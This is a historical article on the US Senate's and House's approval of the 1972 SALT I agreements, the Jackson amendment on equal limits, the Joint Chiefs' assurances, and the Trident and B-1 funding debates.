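# Senate approval of SALT I and the Jackson amendment on equal limits

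## The two agreements of May 1972 and how Congress approved them

SALT I is the usual name for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which the United States and the Soviet Union held from November 1969 to May 1972, and for the two agreements that came out of them. President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for offensive missiles for five years, at levels higher for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Congress approved both by large majorities. To its approval of the Interim Agreement it attached a request that the next treaty not hold US intercontinental forces below Soviet ones. This was the Jackson amendment, the work of Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State. (The better-known Jackson–Vanik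 amendment of 1974 concerns trade.)

### The ABM Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to destroy an incoming missile or its warhead in flight. In 1972 these systems consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and the ABM Treaty limited all three. Secretary of State William Rogers explained the terms in his letter of submittal to Nixon (Department of State, 1972). Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. Each area could have a radius of no more than 150 kilometres, and the two centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that neither side could combine the areas into a nationwide defence. The treaty also banned the development and testing of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

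The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States kept the one it was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but had to abandon a second site in Montana. A 1974 protocol cut each country's allowance to one area, which is why the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limit as 200 interceptors, "later 100".

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress why two nuclear powers would agree to stay undefended, saying that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". Burr (2001) explains in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that if both sides built nationwide defences, each would want more missiles, with more warheads on each, to get through them. The extra warheads would then create pressure for more defences.

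Nixon had not originally sought such a strict limit. In 1969 his administration planned a system of 12 sites, and its funding survived the Senate that August only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Congress went on to fund two sites. According to Burr, weak support in Congress put the larger system out of reach, and by mid-1971 the momentum towards a sharp limit was irresistible. Congress had thus done much to shape the treaty through the budget before the Senate voted on it.

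Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". On 9 May, before the signing, the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated for the record that a failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years might be one such event. The administration promised to tell Congress about that statement when it submitted the agreements.

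### The Interim Agreement and its ceilings

The Interim Agreement covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are based on land, usually in underground silos, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), which are fired from tubes in a submarine's hull. It counted launchers, meaning the silos and tubes. Each side was to check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, which could photograph a silo or a submarine but not the inside of a missile. Both sides promised not to interfere with those means or deliberately hide things from them.

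The agreement counted launchers, so a silo holding a missile with MIRVs, several warheads each aimed at its own target, counted the same as a silo holding a single-warhead missile. The count also ignored differences in throw weight, the payload a missile could carry to its target. The closest the agreement came to limiting missile size was a ban on converting launchers for light or pre-1964 ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, such as the Soviet SS-9, along with an understanding that silos would not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent. The negotiators never agreed on a definition of "heavy." The US delegation announced its own on the day of signature, but it did not bind the Soviet side.

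The agreement did not cover bombers or forward-based systems, the US aircraft in Europe, in Asia and on carriers that could reach the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. A dispute over whether to count forward-based systems had helped to stall the talks in 1970 and 1971. The United States sought a ban on mobile ICBMs but failed to get one, and declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement did not restrict MIRVs either. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* links this to an American lead of some years and argues that the resulting growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of the limits. Rogers's letter confirmed that the United States could go on converting its launchers to take Minuteman III and Poseidon, its two MIRVed missiles. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine argued in the Congressional Record (1972), however, that many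 of these weapons had originally been meant to penetrate a large ABM defence, and that the case for continuing with them had largely gone now that ABMs were held to low levels.

The agreement forbade either side to start new ICBM silos after 1 July 1972 but set no number for ICBMs. The familiar figures come from Rogers's count of what each side had or was building on the day of signature, and the Soviet figure was a US estimate. The numbers for submarines are in a Protocol attached to the agreement. The Protocol gave each side a starting level and a higher ceiling that it could reach only by scrapping older launchers one for one.

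| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, 26 May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Older launchers to scrap to reach the ceiling | 54 | 210 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| ICBM figure plus SLBM ceiling | 1,764 | 2,568 |
| Highest total the rules allowed | 1,710 | 2,358 |

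The last two rows differ because of the replacement rule. Each side could trade old ICBM launchers for an equal number of new submarine tubes, which left its total unchanged. For the United States, the full trade meant giving up 54 launchers, the number of its ageing Titan missiles, and ending with 1,000 ICBMs and 710 SLBMs. For the Soviet Union it meant ending with 1,408 and 950. Replacing an old submarine tube with a new one did not raise the total either. The Soviet Union had to begin dismantling older launchers no later than the day its 741st SLBM launcher on a nuclear-powered submarine went to sea for trials. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) also describes the scheme as a freeze at existing levels with a right to move launchers from land to sea.

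So the Soviet lead in launchers was 648, not the 804 that comes from adding the ceilings as printed. The Soviet Union still had about 38 percent more launchers than the United States, and whether this was fair became the main dispute in the summer's hearings.

Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines, and that the Soviet Union could add to its own fleet if the allies added to theirs. Smith rejected the claim twice, and it never became part of the agreement.

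### Why a treaty and a joint resolution

The US Constitution lets a president ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the House of Representatives has no vote. Rogers recommended this procedure for the ABM Treaty. For the Interim Agreement he recommended a joint resolution, which has the force of law once a simple majority in each house passes it and the president signs it. He justified this by saying that the agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would hold only until the two countries had negotiated a fuller treaty.

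Nixon could not put the agreement into force on his own authority, as presidents do with many lesser international agreements. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, which created the US arms control agency, forbade any action that would oblige the country to reduce or limit its armaments, except under the treaty power or through further legislation by Congress. A joint resolution counts as legislation, so it met this requirement.

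Approving the Interim Agreement by joint resolution brought in the House. Anything the Senate added would become part of a statute, which the House had to accept and the president had to sign, whereas the Senate can attach conditions to a treaty on its own. The agreement was also hard to separate from the ABM Treaty. It could take effect only when the treaty did, and Nixon, who had the Senate's consent to the treaty by early August, did not ratify it until the day he signed the joint resolution, eight weeks later. In the House debate, Representative John Ashbrook quoted the Foreign Affairs Committee's view that the agreement and the treaty were so closely linked that "an understanding of both is essential".

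The wait carried little military risk, because both governments had promised to do nothing in the meantime that the agreements would forbid.

### From signature to entry into force

Nixon was running for re-election that autumn and wanted quick approval, which he had good reason to expect. Smith and his colleagues had given congressional committees thirty closed briefings during the talks, and Scott, the Senate Republican leader, spoke of "strong bipartisan support" in the White House's *Press Conference of Senator Hugh Scott and Congressman Gerald R. Ford*. J. William Fulbright, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was ready to move fast. The harder questions came from the Armed Services Committee, where Jackson sat. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services),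 backed the agreements but tied their support to new weapons.

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August by 88 votes to 2, with 60 needed for a two-thirds majority. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* reports this roll call and names both opponents, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama. One senator gave the result as 86 to 1 in the September debate on the Interim Agreement, but that count includes only one opponent. Buckley and Allen thought it immoral for a country to give up "an available means of defending its population against potential nuclear attack".

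Supporters were also cautious. Gale McGee of Wyoming called the agreements "only a small beginning" and warned that the Soviet Union would lose its reason to bargain if the United States let its strength decline. Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota worried that either side might treat the Interim Agreement as a licence for a new kind of arms race.

The main dates run as follows.

- 26 May: Nixon and Brezhnev signed both agreements. Three days later they signed a declaration of Basic Principles on relations between the two countries.
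- 10 June: Rogers submitted the agreements to Nixon.
- 13 June: Nixon sent them to Congress. The Senate printed his message as Executive L, the document catalogued under U.S. Senate's *ABM treaty and interim agreement and associated protocol* (1972).
- 15 June: Nixon and Kissinger briefed five congressional committees. Nixon said he was not asking Congress to take his decision "on blind faith", according to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), and left the questions to Kissinger.
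- 21 July: The Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously, as NZPA-Reuter's *Changes in Pact Text* reported from Washington. Its resolution on the Interim Agreement was S.J. Res. 241.
- 25 July: The Armed Services Committee heard an academic witness, Van Cleave, whose testimony appears in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1972). The transcript lists two senators as present, Jackson and the chairman, John Stennis of Mississippi. Jackson's aide Richard Perle was also in the room.
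- 3 August: The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty.
- 18 August: The House passed its own resolution on the Interim Agreement, H.J. Res. 1227, by 330 to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972), an entry in a database of congressional votes.
- 14 September: The Senate adopted the Jackson amendment by 56 to 35, the count in Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* (1972), and passed the resolution.
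- 25 September: The House accepted the Senate's changes by 308 to 4, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* (1972) shows.
- 30 September: Nixon signed the joint resolution and ratified the ABM Treaty. The resolution, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), opens by endorsing parts of the Basic Principles, among them a passage on "the principle of equality". At the signing Nixon (1972), in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, called the agreement the beginning of a process that would limit arms and, he hoped, later reduce them.
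- 3 October: The two governments exchanged instruments of ratification for the treaty and notices of acceptance for the Interim Agreement, and both entered into force. The five years of the Interim Agreement would end on 3 October 1977.

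## What the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for in return for their support

On the afternoon of 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed, Admiral Moorer told the White House that he still could not accept the terms on offer in Moscow. By 9:30 that evening, he and the service chiefs had agreed to support them. They attached a condition about new weapons, and a week after the signing they expanded it into three commitments they called "assurances".

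Moorer had been chairman since July 1970. The other chiefs most involved were General William Westmoreland of the Army, General John Ryan of the Air Force and Admiral Elmo Zumwalt of the Navy. Lieutenant General Royal Allison of the Air Force represented the chiefs on the US negotiating team.

### What the Chiefs wanted, 1970 to 1972

The Chiefs could influence the American position by writing to Laird and through Moorer's seat on the Verification Panel, the committee where Kissinger and the agencies argued over what to propose. Their official history, *JCS and National Policy, 1969–1972*, covers both, and mostly describes officers asking for more than Nixon would propose.

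In April 1970 the Joint Chiefs favoured the loosest of four options. It would have allowed each side 1,710 missile launchers and twelve ABM sites, frozen bomber numbers, and placed no limits on MIRVs. Nixon ruled out only that option, very likely because Congress would never have paid for twelve sites.

The August 1970 U.S. proposal limited each side to 1,900 missiles and bombers combined. The Chiefs had wanted 2,140, enough to keep 410 heavy bombers. In October they sent Laird a study of how American forces would fare under the proposal, but Freeman (1970), in *Memorandum From the Vice Director of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Freeman)*, warned him that considering the study did not mean endorsing the proposal. The study's planners had not, for instance, allowed for the largest number of warheads the Soviet SS-9 might carry.

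Four months later the Chiefs agreed to keep backing the August proposal, provided that it stayed a single package, that no approved American programme slowed down, and that the Soviet Union did not use the talks to widen its advantage. Allison had persuaded them almost alone, warning that a major new demand from the Chiefs would bring accusations that the military was sabotaging SALT. They made the same kind of bargain in May 1972, offering their support if the weapons programmes went ahead.

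At the end of June 1971, Moorer (1971), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)*, gave Laird the Chiefs' minimum terms for an agreement. Each side could have four ABM sites. Missile launchers would be frozen at the number in operation that summer, or by December at the latest, and each side could have as many large modern missiles as the other. Both agreements would lapse automatically if the two countries had not completed a fuller treaty on offensive weapons within two years. Moorer also strongly recommended "an active program of hedges" for as long as the agreements lasted. He did not say what the hedges would be, but the assurances of 1972 appear to specify them.

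The Chiefs then lost faith in a freeze altogether. Soviet construction was moving so fast that each delay in the cut-off date added launchers to the Soviet side, and in November 1971 the Chiefs told Laird that a freeze would now leave the Soviet Union some 600 missiles ahead. They proposed equal aggregates, with each side limited to 2,375 strategic weapons, the total they expected the Soviet Union to have once it finished the launchers it was building. They admitted that the United States might never reach that number, but they did not want an agreement that held it to a lower one. Jackson wrote much the same demand into law ten months later.

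In March 1972 the Joint Chiefs repeated the request and added that an unequal interim agreement would set a poor precedent for the permanent one. They also wanted the interim agreement to last no more than thirty months. On 9 March Kissinger told Laird that "if Moorer can't line up the Chiefs, then maybe we shouldn't reappoint him." Moorer's two-year term was due to end on 2 July.

| Subject | What the Chiefs asked for | What the agreements gave |
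|---|---|---|
| Offensive weapons | The same total for both sides | A freeze on launchers at unequal numbers |
| Length of the offensive agreement | Two years, later thirty months | Five years |
| ABM sites for each country | Four, later three | Two |
| End of the ABM limits | Automatic, if no fuller treaty followed in two years | No end date |
| Submarine missiles | Inside the agreement | Inside the agreement |
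| A complete ban on ABM systems | No ban | No ban |
| Research on new kinds of ABM | No limits | Allowed for fixed systems on land |

The Joint Chiefs did not get what they wanted on numbers or time. They had more success protecting what the United States might want to build later, and Nixon tended to agree with them there. On 10 August 1971 they argued to him in person against a complete ABM ban, and two days later he issued instructions that fully adopted their views.

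### Outside the bargaining

From January 1971, Kissinger conducted much of the real negotiation privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and neither the Chiefs nor the official delegation knew. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, transcribes and analyses Nixon's secret recordings from that spring, which show him and Kissinger working to keep the talks from the secretaries of state and defense as well.

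Moorer heard of the breakthrough on 19 May 1971, the day before Nixon announced it. Kissinger told Nixon that the admiral was enthusiastic that Nixon had held out against an agreement on ABMs alone. The official history records a cooler reaction that day, when Moorer remarked to Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, that the Soviets had probably accepted the deal because they no longer felt inferior. Both accounts may be true, since Moorer did want offensive and defensive limits tied together, but Kissinger was reporting to a president who wanted good news.

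The tapes help explain why the White House cared what Moorer thought. Nixon expected trouble from the political right and wanted Kissinger to brief conservative columnists, including William F. Buckley. Kissinger said Moorer's support would be a major help with that group. So a year before the summit, well before anyone had settled the terms, the two men already valued the admiral as someone who could vouch for an agreement to conservatives.

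They valued Moorer less as an adviser. In August 1971 he complained that he was getting the run-around on SALT. Kissinger told him not to worry, because some of the papers in circulation were dummies written to satisfy the doves. The State Department's Office of the Historian judges that the Chiefs, like the departments of State and Defense, were strong bureaucratic players in SALT but "were not the key voices".

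In April 1972 Kissinger negotiated the outline of the submarine limits with Brezhnev in Moscow. Nixon presented it to his advisers on 1 May, and Laird endorsed it. Moorer said that the Chiefs opposed any agreement that would leave the United States permanently inferior, and that they would back this one only if work on Trident, the planned new missile submarine, sped up at once. He said the case for accepting the agreement would rest on American bombers, technology and MIRVs.

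On 19 May Kissinger, accompanied by Moorer, briefed the members of Congress most likely to object, including Jackson. Kissinger told them that the Chiefs had insisted on the right to defend Washington with ABMs. Moorer noted afterwards that this was incomplete, because the Chiefs had been choosing between two pairs of sites and really wanted three sites, two at missile fields and one at the capital. His account does not record him correcting Kissinger, but he did tell the members of Congress that unless they paid for Trident and the B-1, a new bomber, "we could not live with this proposed agreement."

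### The telephone calls of 25 May

By the time the summit opened on 22 May, the only remaining dispute was over which submarine missiles to count. The Soviet Union wanted to leave out those on its older boats, the diesel-powered Golf class and the nuclear-powered Hotel class. On 24 May Moorer told Haig, who was handling the matter at the White House, that the Chiefs could not support this. At six the next morning Haig called to say the Soviets were insisting on it. Moorer recommended delay, and so did the deputy secretary of defense, Kenneth Rush, and the director of central intelligence, Richard Helms.

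Around one in the afternoon Haig passed on a new offer in which the Soviets would scrap the Golfs and keep the Hotels. Moorer and Rush rejected that too, because it would leave the Soviet Union with 84 boats and 1,020 launchers instead of 62 and 950. Moorer wrote in his diary that a hard line would make the Soviets change their position. He also doubted that the Chiefs could defend anything above 62 and 950 before Congress.

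Haig reported that Nixon and Kissinger were in "grievous distress" over the Chiefs' opposition. On a conference call, Moorer told the service chiefs that they could refuse outright or accept a compromise that was better than no treaty. Westmoreland said they could live with a compromise. Zumwalt, far more bitter, compared their position to that of a rape victim being asked for her consent.

At 6:54 p.m. Moorer gave Haig the Chiefs' answer. They still preferred 62 and 950, but if this was the best Nixon could get they would "acquiesce", "provided we accelerate our on-going offensive programs" and improve existing weapons. They also asked for an effort to count any modern missiles the Soviets put on the Golfs.

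Haig replied by reading him a message from Moscow, which said that Nixon would not let a few short-range missiles on old submarines block the agreement and expected senior officials to support it fully. Haig suggested a warmer endorsement. In a second call, just before nine, the Chiefs considered "concur", "endorse", "consent" and "accept". Ryan and Zumwalt disliked "accept" because it implied that they were free to refuse their commander in chief. Zumwalt proposed "in accord", and the others agreed. Moorer phoned in the new text at 9:24.

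The Chiefs changed the verb and dropped their request about the Golf-class submarines. They kept their condition about weapons programmes, the only part of their position that the White House never asked them to soften.

An issue the Chiefs had dropped came up again on 24 July 1972, while Congress was considering the agreements, when Kissinger and Dobrynin signed an undisclosed "clarification" of what counted as a modern missile. Read literally, it could have allowed the Soviet Union unlimited missiles on diesel submarines. Zumwalt learned of it only in mid-1973. The Chiefs pressed for a new definition, and the two governments closed the loophole in 1974, after Jackson had made the matter public.

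### The three assurances

On 2 June, eleven days before Nixon sent the agreements to Congress, the Chiefs wrote to Laird with what the official historian calls their conditions for endorsing the outcome. They wanted "a formalized national program", reviewed every year, that would provide:

- "a broad range of intelligence capabilities and operations to verify Soviet compliance"
- "aggressive improvement and modernization programs"
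- "vigorous research and development"

The Chiefs made their request for intelligence because the agreements relied on satellites instead of inspectors. They had told Laird in 1971 that the United States was highly unlikely to detect secret Soviet research on missile defence. Moorer thought the contest was inherently unfair. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Moorer, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said that anyone could follow American military technology by buying *Aviation Week* and the Congressional Record, while no American could get into a Soviet laboratory.

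Of the assurances the Chiefs sought, modernization involved the most money. Because the Interim Agreement limited little besides launchers, a side with fewer launchers could compensate with better missiles, more warheads or new bombers. The Chiefs had accepted the Soviet lead in launchers for that reason. They now warned Laird that the American advantage could disappear if the Soviets concentrated on MIRVs. They asked him to maintain progress on Trident, the B-1 and a new defence for missile silos, to speed up design work on cruise missiles for submarines, and to secure enough nuclear material for new warheads. They also wanted work on the Washington ABM site to start immediately.

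The Chiefs wanted an explicit commitment to research about as much out of fear of Congress as out of fear of the Soviet Union. In July 1971 they had argued that once an agreement ruled out futuristic ABM systems, Congress would probably never fund research into them. Moorer also had a more general reason, and said in 1986 that for military people nothing was as dangerous as a technological surprise.

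The same letter strongly opposed a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which was not part of SALT. The Chiefs argued that American weapons improvements depended on testing, while the Soviets needed it less because they had long experience of atmospheric tests and greater throw weight. The Chiefs were using their endorsement of SALT to try to prevent a test ban.

The Chiefs warned that unless they received the assurances, the United States could not conclude further talks on offensive weapons without jeopardizing national security. If the agreements broke down or the future talks collapsed, they said, the country would need to build up its strategic forces rapidly. They did not threaten to oppose the agreements Nixon had already signed, and their remaining leverage was over SALT II. Two weeks earlier, Moorer had taken a stronger position, telling members of Congress that the Chiefs could not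 live with the deal unless Congress funded the new weapons.

### Moorer before the Senate

Moorer repeated the Chiefs' position, including their conditions, to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that summer. In the same weeks, he needed the Senate to confirm him for a second term. Nixon had nominated him, whatever Kissinger had said in March, and the nomination reached the Armed Services Committee on 20 June.

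The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of Admiral Thomas H. Moorer, for Reappointment as Chairman* (1972), the printed record of the hearings, contains no bargaining over SALT and no questions about missiles. The first session, on 22 June, lasted five minutes. Jackson praised Moorer's integrity and said that the Senate needed professional advice it could be sure was "intellectually honest". The next day the committee's chairman, Stennis, asked a list of questions from Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa, all about General John Lavelle, an air commander whose pilots had bombed North Vietnam without authority. The committee approved Moorer 14 to 0 on 29 June, and the Senate confirmed him the following day.

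In answering the Lavelle questions, Moorer called civilian control of the armed forces absolute. He said he had not always agreed with the civilians' course, but "I always followed the directive to the letter." Senators who believed him had reason to wonder how much his support for SALT I reflected his own opinion of it.

### Whether Nixon and Congress kept the bargain

In 1986 Moorer recalled that Nixon agreed to every condition and that Laird backed them fully in public. He remembered answering the question from Moscow by telephone and naming the B-1, Trident, better verification and research. This account combines several events. The statement of 25 May named no weapons and did not mention verification. Trident and the B-1 had come up earlier in the month, and the full list dates from 2 June. The account is still accurate in substance, since contemporary records show that conditional support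 was given by telephone and that a list followed.

Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, cancelled the B-1, and Moorer concluded sourly that an officer could never know how stable an agreement with a politician was. The first Trident submarine did not enter service until 1981, and the first B-1 not until 1986. The assurances were promises by one administration, and keeping them depended on annual budgets and the next election.

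The Washington ABM site fared worst. Congress refused to fund it, and the Grand Forks site shut down in 1975. Moorer, the treaty's main military witness, said in the interview that he would not have supported the ABM Treaty had he known that Congress would refuse. His claim deserves some suspicion, because he had notice. Allison had warned the Chiefs in the spring of 1972 that Congress might not fund Washington and that the country might end up with only Grand Forks. Kissinger had been saying since 1971 that Congress would not fund it, though Moorer may have hoped otherwise.

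### Veto or purchase

There is a reasonable case that the Chiefs could have stopped SALT I. The ABM Treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Nixon thought the Chiefs' endorsement mattered enough to ask them, during the Moscow summit, to word it more warmly. The Jackson amendment later passed on an argument the Chiefs had been making privately since November 1971. If they had made it publicly against the agreements, they would have found a receptive audience.

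The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2, with 28 votes to spare. Because the Chiefs supported it, the vote does not show whether the treaty would have passed without their backing.

The Chiefs' veto was weaker than it looked because they could not bring themselves to use it. They said no at one in the afternoon and yes before seven. The Soviet position had not moved toward theirs in between, but Nixon was now unhappy. They had already lost equal totals and the short time limit without threatening to go to the Senate. Ryan and Zumwalt's objection to the word "accept" suggests that they did not think the choice was theirs. They could still withhold their enthusiasm, which Nixon wanted them to show in front of conservative senators.

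The rival view is that the Chiefs obtained assurances in return for support they would have given anyway. Allison thought SALT I had met the objectives with which the Chiefs entered the talks, and the official historian agrees that it accorded fairly well with them. Moorer later called Jackson's amendment a good idea for which nobody could make a case, because the United States had no missile production lines running and could not have caught up within five years, while the Soviets could have gone much further ahead without a freeze. If he believed this at the time, he had good reason to accept the agreement without any assurances.

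However, the Chiefs did recommend delay on 25 May, when delay might have deprived Nixon of his signing ceremony. They had also made their demand long before anyone needed their endorsement, asking in February 1971 that programmes not slow down and calling for hedges that June.

The Chiefs set the terms for their support themselves, and then also received something close to an order to give it. Moorer had named Trident as his condition on 1 May, more than three weeks before the pressure from Moscow. On the night of 25 May, Haig conveyed that Nixon expected full support, but in the Joint Chiefs of Staff history he offers nothing in return. This sequence is evidence against the harshest interpretation of the trade, that the White House told the Chiefs to support the agreement and offered them their weapons in exchange.

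Moorer did not think of the Chiefs' support as a trade. He used that language only for Jackson, whom Nixon later allowed to choose the Chiefs' next SALT representative, General Edward Rowny. In WGBH's *SALT I Negotiations*, a fuller transcript of the 1986 interview, Moorer said that Nixon gave Jackson this choice "in exchange for his support". The OSD Historical Office, which writes the history of the secretary of defense's office, also describes the choice as an unusual privilege.

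Nixon gave up little by agreeing to the Chiefs' conditions, because he wanted the weapons too. On the 1971 tapes, he insisted that his leverage over the Soviets depended on continuing American defence programmes. But Congress would have to fund the weapons, and on 19 May 1971 Laird warned Kissinger and Nixon that the prospect of an arms agreement would make it harder to get money for strategic weapons. The Chiefs' conditions turned the agreements into a reason to provide that money, since senators who wanted them now had to consider the Chiefs' statement that the agreements were safe only if Congress funded the weapons.

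## The weapons money tied to the agreements

On 6 June 1972, eleven days after the Moscow signing, Laird told reporters that he could not support the SALT agreements if Congress rejected money for a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons. On the same day the Senate opened hearings on changes to the defence budget for fiscal 1973 (July 1972 to June 1973). The title of the printed record, U.S. Congress' *Amended military authorization request related to strategic arms limitation agreement* (1972), links those changes to the agreements. But the most expensive weapons at stake had been in the budget since January, and some had been in development for years. The agreements themselves had a smaller effect on the budget and mostly reduced it, because the United States no longer had to pay for the missile defences it had given up.

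### Three weapons the agreements left alone

Trident was a new, larger submarine with a new, longer-range missile. It was called the Undersea Long-Range Missile System, or ULMS, until May 1972. The missile's longer range would let the submarine patrol a much larger area of ocean and still reach its targets, making it harder to find. Trident's launch tubes would in principle have counted towards the American ceiling of 710, but the Interim Agreement would expire in October 1977, and the Navy did not expect the first boat before 1978.

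The Air Force wanted the B-1 to replace the B-52 as a bomber that could get through Soviet air defences. The agreement did not cover bombers.

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead. It flies through the atmosphere under power, while a ballistic missile's rocket motors burn out early and it coasts to its target through space. Since the Interim Agreement limited only ballistic missile launchers, either side could build as many cruise missiles as it liked. In June 1972 the American strategic cruise missile was still in "concept formulation", the stage before engineers settle on a design.

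### Plans older than the agreement

The Trident decision dates from the autumn before the summit. In October 1971, Laird complained in a letter to Kissinger that the Soviet negotiators were getting limits on missile defence without accepting any on offensive missiles (Hunt 2015, *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military*). Laird thought the best answer was to put substantial money into the next budget for early deployment of new missile submarines.

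Instead of waiting for Trident, the Navy could have built more submarines of an existing type, armed with Poseidon missiles, or converted attack submarines to carry missiles. Kissinger saw that this choice would also decide the American position in the talks. If the United States built Poseidon submarines quickly, it would want submarines left out of the agreement so that it could try to match the Soviet fleet. If it waited for Trident, it would have no new submarines for years and would want the Soviet fleet frozen in the meantime.

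The administration chose to wait for Trident but to speed up the programme. David Packard, Laird's deputy, authorized a faster schedule in December 1971, and the White House added money for it to the budget that Nixon sent to Congress on 24 January 1972. Arms control had therefore shaped the Trident programme before there was an agreement for new weapons to compensate for.

The B-1 was older still, with some eleven years of development behind it by 1977, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980). The Minuteman III and Poseidon programmes, which were putting MIRVs on existing launchers, also went ahead as before. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of briefing points from the month of the summit, presents it as a merit that the deal "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV) or can do (ULMS)."

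After the signing, Laird proposed about $168 million of new work for fiscal 1973, a comparatively modest addition, and he wanted planning for the ABM site at Washington to move as fast as possible.

### Laird's threat and Nixon's answer

Laird had nevertheless presented the old programmes as conditions of the new agreements, which worried Rogers, the secretary of state. Shortly before testifying to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 19 June, Rogers raised it with Nixon and Kissinger in the Oval Office. According to the State Department's transcript of the recording, *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, Rogers said that Laird had refused to support ratification without the B-1 and Trident, and had apparently mentioned the Washington ABM site too. Fulbright had told Rogers that he would ask about it.

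Nixon wanted the weapons but did not want them tied to the agreements. He thought that Laird had been "too belligerent, too threatening", though he recognized that Laird was talking to his constituency. A direct link might start a fight with senators who shared Fulbright's views. Rogers pointed out that it could also cause trouble on the right, since Jackson might propose delaying ratification until he saw what happened to the defence budget. Nixon needed the agreements approved quickly and would not accept a delay. The three men agreed that Rogers would say the administration strongly supported both the agreements and the weapons, and that each should be judged on its own merits.

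The Senate heard one position from the State Department and another from the Pentagon. In late July Van Cleave was still telling the Armed Services Committee that Laird and the Chiefs held to their condition. He opposed the agreements but agreed with Laird and the Chiefs about the programmes. He said that people who thought the new weapons were inconsistent with arms control should be unhappy with the agreements.

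Laird never had to say what withdrawing his support would involve. He could probably have done little by the end, because Nixon did not sign the defence appropriation until 28 October, more than three weeks after both agreements had entered into force.

### What limiting missile defence saved

On the day of the Moscow signing, Laird ordered the Army to stop building the ABM site in Montana, suspend future work at the other planned sites, and halt research that the treaty prohibited. Philip Odeen, who worked for Kissinger, estimated how this would affect fiscal 1973 spending. Laird briefed congressional committees before the White House had reviewed the figures, without asking Nixon or sending his changes to the budget office.

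| Fiscal 1973 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Saved by cutting back missile defence | $700 million |
| Cost of the new work Laird proposed | $168 million |
| Net saving, by Odeen's estimate | $540 million |
| Money for speeding up Trident that some senators tried to remove | $500 million |
| Total new defence money, compared with the year before | $1.7 billion more |

The $540 million was less than one percent of the defence appropriation, and the money for speeding up Trident was nearly as large. The Trident money was already in the January budget and would have been there without a summit, so the difference between the two sums is not the cost of SALT I. But a senator who expected the agreements to make defence cheaper could compare the two figures and conclude that nothing had changed.

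Nixon claimed a much larger benefit, suggesting that without the agreements the United States would have to spend an extra $15 billion a year. Van Cleave told the committee that he could not see how the agreements reduced the Soviet threat by that much. Nixon himself did not expect Congress to approve such spending. On the June tape he dismissed a $20 billion increase to catch up with the Soviet Union as "totally unrealistic", since everyone in Congress wanted to hold defence spending down.

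The treaty did save money in a way nobody had intended, because Congress would not fund the Washington ABM site. Kissinger complained on the same tape that Laird, as an expert on Congress, had guaranteed in writing that the site would be funded. Without that advice, Kissinger thought, the United States could have held out for the Montana site. In September the House Appropriations Committee cut the ABM budget by $300 million and eliminated the Washington site.

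### The votes on Trident

The Senate came closest to cutting the new weapons on 27 July, a week before it approved the ABM Treaty with only two senators opposed. Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas Democrat, moved to cut roughly $500 million for faster development and procurement of Trident. Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 718* gives the result as 39 in favour and 47 against, with fourteen senators not voting. Five switched votes would have reversed the result.

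Bentsen's amendment would have changed the pace of the programme without ending it. Even George McGovern, the Democratic candidate for president, wanted to keep developing the submarine. His alternative budget would have cut defence spending to $54.8 billion by fiscal 1975, ended work on the B-1 prototype and stopped the deployment of MIRVs on land-based missiles. Laird told a Senate subcommittee that anyone who adopted that budget should set aside a billion dollars for white flags.

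On 1 August the Senate rejected a $77.63 billion ceiling on new defence money by 33 to 59 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 722*). On 15 September, the day after it adopted the Jackson amendment, it gave final approval to the military procurement bill by 73 to 5 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 826*).

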